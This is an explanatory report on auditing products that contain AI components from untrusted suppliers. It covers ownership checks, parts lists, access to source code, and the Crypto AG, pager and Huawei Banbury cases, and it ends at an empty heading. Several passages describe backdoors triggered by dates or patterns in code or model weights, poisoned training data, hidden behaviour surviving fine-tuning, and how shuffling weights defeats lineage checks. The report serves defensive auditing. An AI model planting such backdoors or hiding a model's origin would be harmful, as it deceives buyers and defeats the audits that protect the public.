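# Auditing and verifying AI components from untrusted foreign suppliers

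## How a supplier can tamper with a civilian device

Auditing an AI component from an untrusted foreign supplier means finding out whether a product with software and a trained model inside it does anything its maker has hidden from the buyer. The products are ordinary ones, such as city buses, security cameras, internet routers, hospital monitors and the equipment that connects solar panels to the grid. An AI component is the trained model together with the code, chip and update channel it needs to work in the product. The supplier is the company that makes or maintains the product, and it is untrusted if it might tamper with the product, by choice or under compulsion, or if somebody else might control its systems. "Untrusted" describes the buyer's doubt and does not imply wrongdoing by the supplier.

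Most computer security is designed on the assumption that the buyer and supplier are on the same side against a third party. Auditors of an untrusted supplier cannot assume this, because the supplier wrote the manual, holds the keys that authorise updates, and usually employs the only engineers who know the product well.

### Inside a driver-assistance unit

A hypothetical city bus has a driver-assistance unit from a foreign supplier. A camera behind the windscreen films the road, and a sealed box next to it warns the driver about pedestrians and applies the brakes if the driver does not react. Units of this kind are common.

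The bottom layer is a chip, which does the computing. Firmware, the stored software that runs a device's hardware, starts the chip, reads the camera and exchanges messages with the internal network that carries commands to the brakes. The application code runs on top of the firmware. It sends each camera image to the model, receives a result such as "person, eight metres, 94% confident", and determines whether to sound the alarm or brake. The model is a large file of numbers. The supplier can replace any of this software through the update channel, a mobile data link. The link also connects the device to a remote service, whose servers and technicians read fault logs and may be able to change settings or restart the unit.

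Programmers write firmware and application code as source code, text that other programmers can read. A program called a compiler translates this text into a binary, the machine-readable version that the supplier installs on the device. The bus operator receives only the binary. Specialists can work backwards from it to find out what the program does, but the process is slow, and they don't have the names and comments that programmers used to explain each part.

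Developers train a model instead of writing its rules by hand. They start with a very long formula containing millions of adjustable numbers, show it a street photograph, compare its answer with the right one, and adjust every number slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this over an enormous number of photographs. The final numbers are called weights, and nobody can find a rule such as "brake for children" by reading them. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) separates "symbolic" artifacts such as scripts, whose behaviour a person can infer by reading them, from "trained" artifacts such as weights, whose behaviour nobody can infer by inspection alone. This makes tampering with a model's training harder for an auditor to detect. Security tools can flag a suspicious change in code, but *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) points out that a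 poisoned training example blends into what the model has learned and leaves no obvious trace.

Even the readable part is large. Cesarano and Monperrus traced all the dependencies of 48 widely used open-source projects that together make up a typical AI system, and found 11,508 software packages and about 392 million lines of code. A bus unit needs only a fraction of the software in this data-centre system, but its supplier also assembles much of its software from other people's work and may not have read it all.

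### Four forms of tampering, three adversaries

A backdoor is a deliberately hidden function that lets someone bypass or change a system's normal behaviour. Its trigger is the input, date or context that activates it. In the bus, a few extra lines of application code could make the unit ignore pedestrians after a certain date, or whenever the camera sees a particular pattern on a roadside poster. Training can put the same behaviour into the weights. Security researchers investigating passenger trains that had been immobilised traced the cause to code from the trains' manufacturer.

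A supplier who worries about discovery may prefer to plant a weakness that looks like a mistake. For example, the firmware might not check the length of incoming messages, which would let anyone who knows about the gap take over the unit by sending an overlong one. Honest programmers often make this error, so an auditor who finds it cannot show that it was deliberate, and the supplier can apologise, issue a repair and keep the contract.

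A supplier with legitimate remote access can misuse it without hiding any code in the device. If the contract lets the supplier send updates, it can send one that stops the whole fleet. The operator can't detect this in advance by inspecting the installed software, because the harmful code arrives with the update. Operators have already found this kind of access in buses on the road.

The supplier can also alter the device physically by adding a radio, substituting a chip, or inserting something that is not electronic.

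What a check can achieve depends on who does the tampering. A willing supplier controls the product, the paperwork and the answers that auditors get. A compelled supplier has the same means but acts under government orders or pressure from someone with leverage over it. Its past conduct may be spotless, and the order may arrive years after the sale. An outsider who has broken into an honest supplier's systems is in a weaker position, since the supplier will want to help the investigation and its records may contain evidence of the intrusion. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a case from early 2026, when attackers got into the automated release process of LiteLLM, a software package that connects programs to AI models, and published a version that stole users' passwords and access keys.

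### Crypto AG: a weakness that passed for a mistake

The longest documented case of tampering by a supplier involves Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold machines for encrypting diplomatic and military messages. From 1970, the CIA and the West German foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly owned the company in equal shares. The German broadcaster DW puts the number of customer countries at more than 120, while a University of Warwick summary puts it at over sixty.

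The American codebreaking agency NSA was already designing weak ciphers for the company in the mid-1960s, before the purchase, according to Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*, a technical history that draws on internal papers of both services. A cipher machine of this type produces a long stream of apparently random characters and mixes it with the message, so anyone who can predict the stream can read the message. Users of one mechanical model, the CX-52, could set it up so badly that the stream soon repeated itself. Peter Jenks of the NSA made the cycle longer, which any customer could confirm, but he also gave the wheels a predictable motion that he could exploit. Crypto AG sold the result as the more secure version. Jenks then used the same idea in electronic circuits, and by about 1980 the NSA was reading 96% of the traffic it intercepted from the electronic machines.

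Several people found weaknesses. In 1979 Jürg Spörndli, a company engineer who knew nothing of the owners, worked out that he could break the firm's main product line if he had 100 characters of a message in plain text. The Argentine navy discovered the same thing a few months later and summoned the chief executive to Buenos Aires. The Argentines accepted the replacement cipher he offered, which the NSA had designed and which was harder to break but still breakable. Another "improved" version followed in 1981. It resisted the attack Spörndli had found, but the agencies could read its messages as easily as before. Expert analysis of the design turned up real flaws, but it did the customers little good because they took each flaw for an accident and let the same supplier repair it.

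Investigations of the company had less success. Hagelin's shares were bearer shares, which belong to whoever holds the paper, and they passed through a chain of intermediaries. A Liechtenstein law firm dealt with a German trust company, which dealt with a German federal property office, and none of them knew about the CIA. GPDel's *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), the report of the Swiss parliamentary delegation that oversees the intelligence services, describes the police investigations. In 1977 the company's former head of research correctly told the federal police that German and American intelligence owned the firm and had it build weaknesses into machines for export. In 1994 the police questioned a salesman whom Iran had imprisoned for nine months, and 20 other current and former employees and board members. They traced the ownership as far as a Liechtenstein foundation with West German capital,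 but the final report of 1995 said they had not established who the owners were. A foreign customer with a questionnaire had little chance of finding out what a national police force could not establish in the company's own country.

The Swiss also tried a technical examination. Since the company made strong and weak versions of its machines, they needed one that it had sold abroad, and they didn't obtain a suitable device from a neighbouring country until 1982. A year later the army's signals office reported that it could neither prove nor finally rule out tampering. It had found only that the machine's logic circuit didn't match the description in the user manual. Similarly, a buyer of buses needs to examine a unit from its own delivery, because a demonstration model or another customer's unit may not have been tampered with.

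GPDel concluded that Crypto AG never delivered weak devices to the Swiss authorities, and gave much of the credit to the government's own cryptologists, who could check the machines and influence their design. It probably gave them too much credit. The owners' original arrangement allowed Switzerland, among other countries, to buy secure equipment, so the cryptologists may have found no weaknesses because the devices had none. GPDel itself notes that a different company did sell insecure devices to the federal administration.

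The firm also does not fit neatly under one kind of adversary. In the 1950s the Americans could have ruined Hagelin's market by releasing their surplus wartime cipher machines, and in 1960 they paid him $600,000 for lost sales. He was both under pressure and willing to cooperate. Most of his engineers did not know about the arrangement.

### The pagers: an alteration no software audit would find

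On 17 September 2024, thousands of pagers exploded in Lebanon, most of them held by members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese political party and armed group. Walkie-talkies exploded the next day. *How Israel's bulky pager caught Hezbollah unaware* (2024), a Reuters investigation published by Dawn, counted 39 dead and more than 3,400 wounded in the two attacks. Two former agents of Mossad, the Israeli foreign intelligence service, later said on American television that Mossad had manufactured the pagers itself. CBS News' report of that interview, *Israel's spy agency, Mossad, spent years orchestrating Hezbollah walkie-talkie, pager plots*, gives lower figures of about 30 dead and 3,000 injured.

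Reuters, drawing on a Lebanese source and photographs of a dismantled battery pack, reported that the pagers' batteries held a thin, six-gram sheet of plastic explosive between two cells, with a strip of highly flammable material as the detonator. The detonator had no metal parts, so X-rays did not show it. Hezbollah checked the pagers with airport security scanners when they arrived in February, but the scanners raised no alarm.

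Auditing the software would not have found the explosives either. A message that appeared to come from Hezbollah's own leadership set them off through a switch inside the pager, according to press accounts collected in Ynet's *Hezbollah suspicion prompts Israel to rush Lebanon pager attack, report says*. A code reviewer might at most have noticed a routine that responded to one particular message by doing something odd with the power supply. The code could not have shown the explosives between the battery cells, and comparing the installed program with its source would have found no differences.

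Weighing the pager's battery pack and testing its power might have exposed the tampering. The pack weighed 35 grams but delivered only a fraction of the power expected from a battery of that weight, because explosive and wrapping took up about a third of its volume. Hezbollah noticed that the batteries drained too quickly but kept handing out the pagers. Cutting open one pack would have revealed the explosive. Hezbollah could not have compared the pager or its battery with an untampered one, because neither was sold on the open market.

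That gap was also the weak point in the supplier's story, and Mossad worked hard to fill it. The pager carried the brand of Gold Apollo, a real Taiwanese company, under a real licence agreement. Gold Apollo's founder said afterwards that a Hungarian firm had designed and made the device, Fortune (2024) reported. Hezbollah already dealt with the saleswoman, who by the agents' account did not know whom she was working for. Online battery shops listed the fake battery, and forum users praised it. "You want to make sure that if they look, they find something," a former Israeli intelligence officer told Reuters. But a website that advertised the pager gave the address of a Hong Kong company that did not appear in Hong Kong's register.

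Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said in 2025 that he brought the pager operation forward by about three weeks after learning that Hezbollah had sent three pagers to Iran for scanning (Ynet, *Iran was set to scan Hezbollah pagers*). His account fits what American officials had said a day after the explosions (Axios, *Israel conducted Lebanon pager attack fearing Hezbollah was onto the operation*, 2024). A supplier who can set off a device can do so on hearing of an inspection, which is a reason to inspect before anyone carries the device or rides in it. Long trouble-free service is also weak evidence that a device is safe, since the walkie-talkies had lain dormant for ten years.

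### The same file, or a safe file

Much of what suppliers offer as proof of security is integrity checks, which test whether a file or device is unchanged from a reference version. The usual method is to compare hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing a single character in the file changes the hash completely. The bus operator computes the hash of the firmware on the unit and compares it with the one the supplier has published. If the two match, the files are the same.

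A matching fingerprint shows that nobody altered the file on its way from the supplier. The file could still be harmful, because the fingerprint also matches if the supplier added a backdoor before computing it. The attackers in the LiteLLM case published through the project's own release process, so a customer who compared the download with the official release would have seen nothing wrong. Banerjee and Aarne define AI integrity more broadly, as freedom from "secret or unauthorized modifications". A supplier's secret backdoor violates this definition but passes the fingerprint test.

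The check establishes even less for weights. Developers who repeat a training run do not get bit-for-bit identical weights, so, as Cesarano and Monperrus observe, a matching fingerprint does not show whether the weights came from the process the supplier describes. Integrity checks are still useful because, once an auditor has thoroughly examined one copy of the software, the operator can use fingerprints to confirm that four hundred buses run that exact copy.

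A buyer would therefore apply the checks in roughly this order. It first investigates the supplier and lists the product's parts, because this costs little and may settle the matter, and it takes a few delivered units apart at the same stage. Next it asks for the source code, searches it for hidden functions, and confirms that the binary on the bus was built from it. Signatures, attestation (signed statements about what a device runs or how someone produced a file) and training records help to show that the delivered version is the one examined, and give some evidence of where the weights came from. The buyer then searches the weights separately, and afterwards tests the whole unit's behaviour for conditions that might trigger something hidden. It isolates any part it still cannot verify from important systems, or leaves that part out of the bus. Many buyers will not be able to complete all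 these checks, since a supplier can refuse to hand over the source code.

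## Investigating the supplier and listing the parts

Before anyone opens a driver-assistance unit, the bus operator finds out who owns the supplier, which governments have power over it, and who will be able to change the unit once the buses are running. The operator then asks for a list of the unit's parts. Most of the answers come from the supplier or from papers the supplier has filed, so the hard part is finding independent evidence to check them against.

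### Ownership and control

The operator's lawyers start with the company registers and trace share ownership upwards until they reach named people, a stock exchange listing or a state. They also look for anyone who has control without a majority of shares, such as a founder with special voting rights or a lender who could call in a large debt. Then they work downwards through the subsidiaries, because the company that signs the contract may be only a sales office, while a sister company in another country employs the programmers. Job advertisements and engineers' public profiles often reveal such arrangements.

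An owner determined to stay hidden can defeat such a search, as the CIA did at Crypto AG. A supplier can also lie. Oxygen Forensics sells tools for extracting data from phones and computers. In September 2026 US prosecutors accused its chief executive and a Russian national of concealing the firm's Russian ownership and software development from federal buyers. Murdoch (2026), in *Russian-linked software sold to US government as CEO allegedly hid Russian control*, reported two arrests. No court has yet tested the charges. Still, a buyer should get answers about ownership in writing, since a false written answer is grounds for cancelling the contract and perhaps for prosecution.

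### Laws that can compel a supplier

For each country where the supplier has owners, staff or servers, the lawyers need to know what the government can demand from the supplier, whether the supplier may tell its customers about a demand, and whether it can fight the demand in court.

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires all organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work and to keep its secrets. Lawyers disagree about how far this duty goes. The Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, in an opinion that Huawei gave to American regulators in 2018, argued that no Chinese law lets the government order a manufacturer to plant a backdoor. Another Chinese rule, in force since 2021, may matter more in practice. It requires companies to report security flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days of learning of them. The ministry can therefore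 know about a flaw in a bus unit before the operator has a repair, even if nobody planted a backdoor.

Western governments have powers of this kind too. The American CLOUD Act of 2018 lets US authorities demand data that a provider controls, even if it is stored abroad. European customers object to this, and *Rubio lässt US-Diplomaten den CLOUD Act verteidigen* (Seyfferth, 2026) reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio told US diplomats in November 2026 to defend the law. The Act gives no power to alter a product. Britain went further, according to a Washington Post report in early 2025, by secretly ordering Apple to open up its customers' encrypted backups. Apple then withdrew its strongest backup encryption from users in Britain.

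Apple's British customers learned of the order only through a leak. A supplier's statement that it has never received a demand is weak evidence in any country that forbids disclosure, because a supplier under a secret order would have to say the same thing.

### Who can change the product after the sale

An operator should ask where the developers work, where the update servers are, who holds the keys that authorise updates, and whether the buses will accept an update without the operator's consent. These answers can matter more than where the supplier is registered.

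In July 2026, a $1.4 million White House app that Federal Aviation Administration staff and other federal employees had to install turned out to contain code from Elfsight. The company, which sells ready-made features for websites and apps, was founded in the Russian city of Tula in 2016. Researchers at the firm Atomic Computer found that Elfsight's servers controlled some of the app's JavaScript files, small programs that run inside the app, according to SC Media's *US federal workers mandated to use app with Russian-founded vendor's code* (2026). Whoever runs those servers can change what part of the app does, even after an inspection.

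The evidence about Russia is more indirect. Elfsight markets itself as European, but its Russian company was still active and hiring developers in 2026, and its founders kept accounts at sanctioned Russian banks and travelled to Russia. Russian law can compel companies to share user data with the state. These facts suggest that the Russian government could put pressure on Elfsight, but SC Media reports no instance of it doing so. Elfsight says it has received no such requests, and White House officials defended the app's security. Elfsight's control over the files is worrying even without the Russian link, because a hacker who broke into its servers would gain the same control.

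### What the US government published about Acronis

Acronis, a company based in Switzerland, makes backup and security software. To copy and restore a whole computer, such software needs root access, which lets it read and change nearly everything on the machine. In 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove Acronis software.

The procedure goes back to 2017, when DHS barred agencies from using products of the Russian security company Kaspersky. Congress followed in 2018 with a law that set up a standing council to review suppliers, according to Mayer Brown's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG* (2025). Government bodies and outsiders can refer a supplier to the council. It considers public and non-public information and recommends whether to exclude the supplier, according to Inside Government Contracts' *First Order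 Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025). DHS then decides for civilian agencies, the Pentagon for defence agencies, and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence services.

The Director issued the first order against Acronis in September 2025. The public notice gave no justification, as the law firm Wiley Rein noted in *First FASC Order Could Broadly Impact ICT Supply Chains and National Security*. DHS signed a second order on 31 July 2026 and gave some reasons, including the software's root access to customers' systems. Agencies had 180 days to remove the software and 60 days to request an exception. But DHS did not publish the notice until 30 October, after the deadline for exceptions had passed, as Wiley Rein's *DHS Extends Acronis Exclusion and Removal to Civilian Agencies* (2026) notes.

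US officials had been examining Acronis's Russian ties across several administrations, according to *US order to purge Acronis tied to years of scrutiny* (DiMolfetta, 2026). A former DHS official said one question was whether Russian employees still helped develop the products, The Moscow Times reports in *США запретили госведомствам использовать софт Acronis* (2026). Acronis had left Russia in early 2022 and later passed to a Swedish investment fund, EQT X, but the exit "didn't help", according to the headline of CNews' *Бегство из России не помогло* (2026). The officials' question was sensible, because a change of shareholders does not by itself change who wrote the code or who understands it.

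Any customer can confirm that the product has root access. The claim that Russia might exploit this access is an inference from the company's history, and the published accounts describe no backdoor or stolen data. The council may have seen more evidence, but a city bus operator cannot examine what the council has not published, so the order is of limited use as a model for judging another supplier.

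### Contract terms

The operator has the most leverage before it signs. A useful contract requires the supplier to name its owners and subcontractors, disclose where its developers and servers are, and give notice before any of these change. It also lets the operator refuse or delay updates, and take apart a few delivered units of its choice without losing the warranty. Licence terms often forbid customers to reverse-engineer binaries, so the contract should expressly allow it. The supplier's duties must also bind its subcontractors, or the supplier can truthfully say it does not have the information the operator requests.

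American federal contracts impose such duties but require only a limited search. When a new exclusion order may affect a contractor's products, the contractor must make a "reasonable inquiry" and report any banned item it finds within three business days, with further details within ten more. According to Wiley Rein, a newer version of the clause allows 72 hours for the first report, and orders from DHS apply to older contracts only if the agency amends them. The federal rules define a reasonable inquiry as a search of information the contractor already has and expressly do not require an audit, so a contractor who has never asked what is inside a component may have nothing to report.

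### What a parts list records

A parts list, or software bill of materials (SBOM), is a formal inventory of the software components in a product. Under the minimum contents the US government set out in 2021, it should include each component's supplier, name, version and any other identifier, the dependencies between components, and who compiled the list and when. SPDX and CycloneDX are two common machine-readable formats.

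The lists became popular for dealing with honest mistakes. In December 2021 researchers disclosed a severe flaw in Log4j, a free component that programmers use to record what their software does. Organisations worldwide had to work out which of their products contained it. A bus operator with an SBOM for every product can search for "Log4j" and find out within minutes which ones do. It can also look up who maintains each component, and whether the unit contains anything from a company it wants to avoid.

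Buyers without a list must find the components themselves. In 2026 researchers at Purdue University, West Point and Florida International University did this for more than 220 apps aimed at US military personnel. SC Media's *Military-focused apps contain foreign-sourced code, raising data security concerns* (2026) reports that nearly two-thirds contained software development kits (SDKs), packages that other companies supply for jobs such as advertising or counting users. About 16 of the apps (7%) contained code from countries that the Pentagon regards as adversaries. Twelve apps included HMS Core, a package from China's Huawei.

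The researchers saw no data going to Huawei, but they warned that this could happen later because SDKs can receive remote updates. Developers also have an innocent reason to include HMS Core, since it provides services that apps need on Huawei phones. The study's stronger finding, which did not concern nationality, was that 40% of the apps collected or shared more data than their app-store entries disclosed. Neither Google nor Apple tells users where an app's components come from, so the service members had no easy way to find out.

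A supplier can leave an item off an SBOM on purpose, or by accident if a programmer copied code from another project years ago and nobody recorded its origin. The remaining entries won't reveal the omission. Auditors can catch some omissions by extracting the firmware and scanning it for text and code patterns from known components. If the scan finds a communications library that is missing from the list, auditors can ask the supplier to explain why. But the scan recognises only components that somebody has catalogued. It would miss a backdoor that the supplier wrote for this one product, and a parts list would include that code under a general entry such as "braking application, version 4.2".

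### AI-BOMs and hidden base models

An ordinary SBOM might record the bus unit's pedestrian detector as a single file. An AI-BOM extends the list to models and datasets. Both common formats now have fields for the type of model, the data that trained it, how the developers processed that data, how well the model performed in tests, and its known limits. CycloneDX also has a "pedigree" field for a component's ancestors, which matters because most companies start with a finished model, called a base model, instead of training one from scratch. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples for a particular job.

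Fine-tuning makes it easy to hide which base model a company started from. It changes the weights slightly, so the file gets a new hash, and the company can give it a new name. No automatic process records the base model. On Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing models, the uploader enters it by hand and may leave it out.

American companies have disclosed their use of Chinese base models to very different degrees. Perplexity, a search company, said in February 2025 that its R1 1776 model was a retrained version of DeepSeek's R1. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said later that year that the company's customer-service agent relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen models. But when Cursor, which makes a popular AI coding tool, launched its Composer 2 model in March 2026, the announcement did not mention that it was based on a Chinese model. A user spotted "kimi" in an identifier that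 the service transmitted, which Cursor could have prevented by renaming the identifier. Cursor then confirmed that it had started from Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, and a co-founder called the omission a mistake, TechCrunch reported.

Published figures for the spread of Chinese base models measure different things. *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025), by Stanford researchers, reports that 63% of new fine-tuned or otherwise derived models on Hugging Face in September 2025 were based on Chinese models. That figure counts uploads, many of which hardly anyone uses. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts downloads from the same site, and attributes 17.1% to Chinese developers and 15.8% to American ones over the year to August 2025. The often-repeated claim that 80% of American start-ups use Chinese models comes from a remark the investor Martin Casado made to The Economist in 2025, but he was talking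 only about start-ups that use open models, which are a minority. None of these figures measures the share of finished products that contain a Chinese model, and there is no public register from which to calculate it.

US agencies now need to know the answer because a DHS order against DeepSeek, published in October 2026, also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the stated concerns include data going to servers in China, possible malware and the overall risk to federal systems. The concern about data applies to DeepSeek's own app and online service. It doesn't apply in the same way to an American company that runs downloaded weights on its own computers, since a file of weights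 cannot send data by itself. But the downloaded weights could contain a hidden behaviour, which may survive fine-tuning. Researchers have tested Chinese coding models for this.

An auditor who has the weights of both models can check a claim that one was fine-tuned from the other. Developers normally start training from random numbers, so the weights of two separately trained models are almost unrelated, while a fine-tuned model's weights usually stay close to the original's. The auditor treats the two sets of weights as lists of numbers, a and b, and computes their cosine similarity, (a · b) / (|a| |b|). The result is near 1 if one model was fine-tuned from the other and near 0 if they were trained separately.

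A supplier can defeat this simple version by shuffling the weights. Suppose part of a model computes B·f(A·x), where x is the input, A and B are tables of weights, and f acts on each number separately. If P is a table that only rearranges the order of the numbers, then (B·Pᵀ)·f(P·A·x) gives exactly the same output. But the shuffled weights no longer line up with the parent's, so the similarity drops sharply. Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, developed a test that still works after such shuffling.

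Comparing weights is little help if the supplier used another model only as a teacher. In January 2025 DeepSeek published several models that it had made by training Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama on answers written by its own R1. An AI-BOM that gave only the base model would list the Llama versions as American, even though their teacher was Chinese. To catch this, the auditor would have to rely on the supplier for an honest account of the training data.

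### Opening the device

Technicians can check the parts list more independently by taking a unit apart. They photograph each circuit board, read the markings on the chips, look up what the chips do and check them against the supplier's documents. They look especially for antennas, SIM cards and anything else that could communicate. They also run the unit in a shielded room and record its radio signals, but this test will miss a radio that stays silent until someone contacts it.

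Reuters reported in May 2025 that American experts who took apart Chinese-made solar inverters had found communication devices not listed in the product documents. Inverters turn the current from solar panels into the kind the grid uses, and grid operators worry that somebody could switch off many at once. One of Reuters' two anonymous sources said that over the previous nine months experts had also found undocumented devices, including cellular radios, in batteries from several Chinese suppliers. A cellular radio would let somebody reach the equipment without passing through the owner's firewall, which filters traffic from the internet.

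Reuters's sources would not name the manufacturers or say how many devices the experts had found, and Reuters could not determine how many products the experts had examined. The US Department of Energy said that such a function might not be malicious, but that buyers needed to know the full capabilities of what they bought. The Chinese embassy objected to what it called the distortion and smearing of China's achievements. An innocent explanation is possible, because many inverters have radios for remote monitoring, and a factory may put the same board into several models without updating every manual. Without photographs, part numbers or a record of what the radios transmitted, outsiders cannot tell whether the manufacturers hid a communication channel or just documented their products carelessly.

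A second report, published by Reuters in September 2025, described a US Federal Highway Administration advisory about undocumented cellular radios in foreign-made inverters and battery systems that power roadside equipment. The advisory recommended that road authorities list their inverters, scan them for unexpected signals and remove undocumented radios. It makes the first report harder to dismiss as a rumour, but it may rest on the same discoveries, and it doesn't show that anyone used a radio for sabotage.

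An attacker may not need a hidden radio. Reuters also reported that someone in China disabled inverters in the United States and elsewhere in November 2024, which led to a commercial dispute between two suppliers, Sol-Ark and Deye. A perfect parts list would not have prevented this for an operator whose inverters have a documented connection to their maker.

### From nationality to risk

A buyer can infer from a supplier's nationality who might be able to give it orders, but not whether anyone has. Nationality would have been a poor guide to the risk from Crypto AG's Swiss cipher machines or Hezbollah's Taiwanese-branded pagers.

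Buyers can reasonably answer that an order may come long after the sale, so waiting for evidence of misconduct means waiting too long. That argument is strong for a product that could hurt people and that its supplier can change at any time, such as a braking unit with a remote update channel, but much weaker for a device that never connects to anything. The same law applies to both suppliers, so a buyer who considers only the supplier's country will treat them alike.

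The argument also applies to suppliers from friendly countries. In June 2026 a US government order forced the American company Anthropic to block access to its best AI model, according to Zeitungsverlag Waiblingen's *Anthropic sperrt Top-KI-Modell nach Regierungs-Anordnung* (2026). Rhein-Zeitung's *US-Sperre für KI-Software löst Sorgen in Digitalbranche aus* (2026) reported that Bitkom, the German digital industry's association, said the episode showed how dependent Germany and Europe are on the United States for powerful models. In this case the government openly ordered a supplier to withhold a product, rather than secretly ordering it to alter one.

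Anthropic has also come under suspicion from its own government. It had sought assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

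That argument closely resembles the published case against Acronis, except that it involves no foreign country. It concerns what a supplier could do with its access, and nearly every company that maintains an AI component has such access. The California ruling points to the opposite risk, that a government can use claims of supply-chain risk to punish a supplier for something else. Anthropic could at least contest the decision in open court, and a buyer comparing countries' laws on compulsion should count that in favour of a supplier's home country. The company asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and in mid-November the ruling against it still stood.

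## Getting access to the source code

After the background checks, the bus operator asks the supplier for the source code of the driver-assistance unit. Many suppliers refuse, because a competitor who obtained the code could copy years of work. A supplier who agrees will set conditions, which largely determine how much the auditors can learn.

The contract should spell out what "source code" includes. Program text is of limited use without the build scripts (the instructions for assembling the finished program), the compiler and its settings, and any third-party libraries. For an AI component, the operator should also ask for the model's weights and training code. Some of this may belong to other companies. A supplier that licenses its operating system from another firm may have no right to share the source code, and the auditors then have to ask that firm, which has no obligation to the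 operator.

### Where auditors read the code

Large software companies often invite customers to read source code in a reading room, which they call a transparency centre. Microsoft has shown Windows code to governments since 2003 and opened its first centre in 2014. Kaspersky opened one in Zurich in 2018. Visitors read the code under supervision on the supplier's computers and cannot take copies away. The supplier decides which products to show, and visitors can generally use only the analysis tools already installed there. Kaspersky lets visitors build its software from the source and compare the result with the version on sale. Without this comparison, auditors cannot tell whether the code on the screen is the code in the product.

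A government laboratory works on products that the law requires suppliers to submit. India tests surveillance cameras this way. The *Procedure for CCTV Testing Evaluation and Certification* (2024), from the Indian IT ministry's testing directorate, STQC, describes the aim as verifying the manufacturer's claims. The laboratories examine the camera itself but may see little of its code. *India's alarm over Chinese spying rocks the surveillance industry* (Kalra, 2025) explains that companies run analysis tools on their own source code and submit the reports. The laboratories may ask for the code itself if the camera uses a proprietary communication protocol instead of a standard one such as Wi-Fi. The *Pretest Form* (2024) from BIS, the Indian standards bureau, asks some applicants for code snippets showing how their software uses the trusted execution environment, an isolated part of the chip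 that protects secrets such as keys. A state that wanted its laboratory to build the camera's program would have to demand the complete code and the build tools, because snippets are not enough.

In a jointly governed centre, the supplier pays for a permanent laboratory, while the government vets the staff and makes the final decision on what they examine. The auditors can hold the complete code, write their own analysis tools and try to build each product themselves. Britain set up such a centre with Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications equipment maker.

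The supplier can also deposit the code with a third party, an arrangement called escrow. Normally, a specialist company keeps a copy of the code for the products named in the contract and releases it to the customer only if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops maintaining them. An operator that wants an audit has to negotiate a separate right for an independent auditor to examine the deposit with its own tools. It should also pay the escrow company to build the program from the deposit, because otherwise missing files, or files that are years out of date, may go unnoticed. One advantage of escrow over a reading room is that the supplier cannot quietly change the deposited copy once auditors start asking questions.

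### The Huawei centre in Banbury

Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010. It did so under an agreement with the British government, made because operators were installing more and more Huawei equipment in the national telephone and broadband networks. The centre belonged to Huawei's British subsidiary, and in 2013 Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee objected that the company was in effect policing itself. The National Security Adviser then reviewed the centre and published a summary that December, the UK government's *Huawei cyber security review* (2013). An oversight board followed in early 2014.

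The head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, chaired the board, and a senior Huawei executive was deputy chair. Officials from several ministries and representatives of the telecoms operators were also members. According to the terms of reference in the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021), members worked by consensus, but when they disagreed, GCHQ could decide. GCHQ also led the appointment of the centre's senior managers.

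Huawei employed the auditors, but they needed Developed Vetting, the security clearance that members of the intelligence services hold. Vetting usually took six months, during which recruits worked under escort. One recruit failed it in 2018 and had to leave. The centre moved to a new building that year, and British government security teams and Huawei's headquarters inspected it. The HCSEC Oversight Board (2019) reported that Huawei approved the building to hold all its source code.

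The NCSC, the operators and the centre set priorities together, and the NCSC approved the final programme. The aim was to evaluate every relevant product at least once every two years. In practice, the operators' purchases shaped the list. In a 2019 answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Cabinet Office*, a minister described the centre as a private entity whose plan followed the operators' commercial rollout. During 2020, a contractual matter, which the board did not explain, limited which products the NCSC could choose. The board responded that neither contracts nor negotiations should constrain that choice.

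The accounting firm Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence every year. Its staff reviewed budgets, hiring, purchasing, planning and reporting to check whether Huawei's headquarters could exert undue influence, and consistently found no major problem. They did not assess the technical quality of the centre's work. They also did not examine physical access to the building or access to the centre's computers, so the audit could not have revealed whether headquarters was reading the centre's files.

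In its audit for 2020, Ernst & Young noted that the letter delegating authority to the centre's managing director had expired on 20 December without a replacement, and that six of nine requests for hardware had arrived late. Huawei later issued the letter. Earlier audits had also found late deliveries. The oversight board was satisfied that neither problem had affected the centre's work, and slow administration may have been the only cause. But the centre relied on Huawei to sign the letter and ship test equipment, and an uncooperative supplier could have withheld either to obstruct an audit.

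In 2020 the centre had 39 staff and produced 30 reports. Of these, 24 covered individual products, five covered operators' installations that combined several products, and one covered software quality. The total was lower than usual because pandemic restrictions kept the secure building half-empty, and the auditors could do their core work only there. In 2019 they had completed 42 product evaluations.

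The HCSEC Oversight Board also reported that, for eight product builds in 2020, the auditors could link the source code to the software in British networks and explain any differences. The previous year's report gives the same number, so some or all of these may be the same builds. The auditors could not be confident that they had been reading the right code until the centre matched these builds, nearly a decade after it opened. Huawei promised to make such matching possible for every official release sold to British operators from December 2020.

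### What the auditors found

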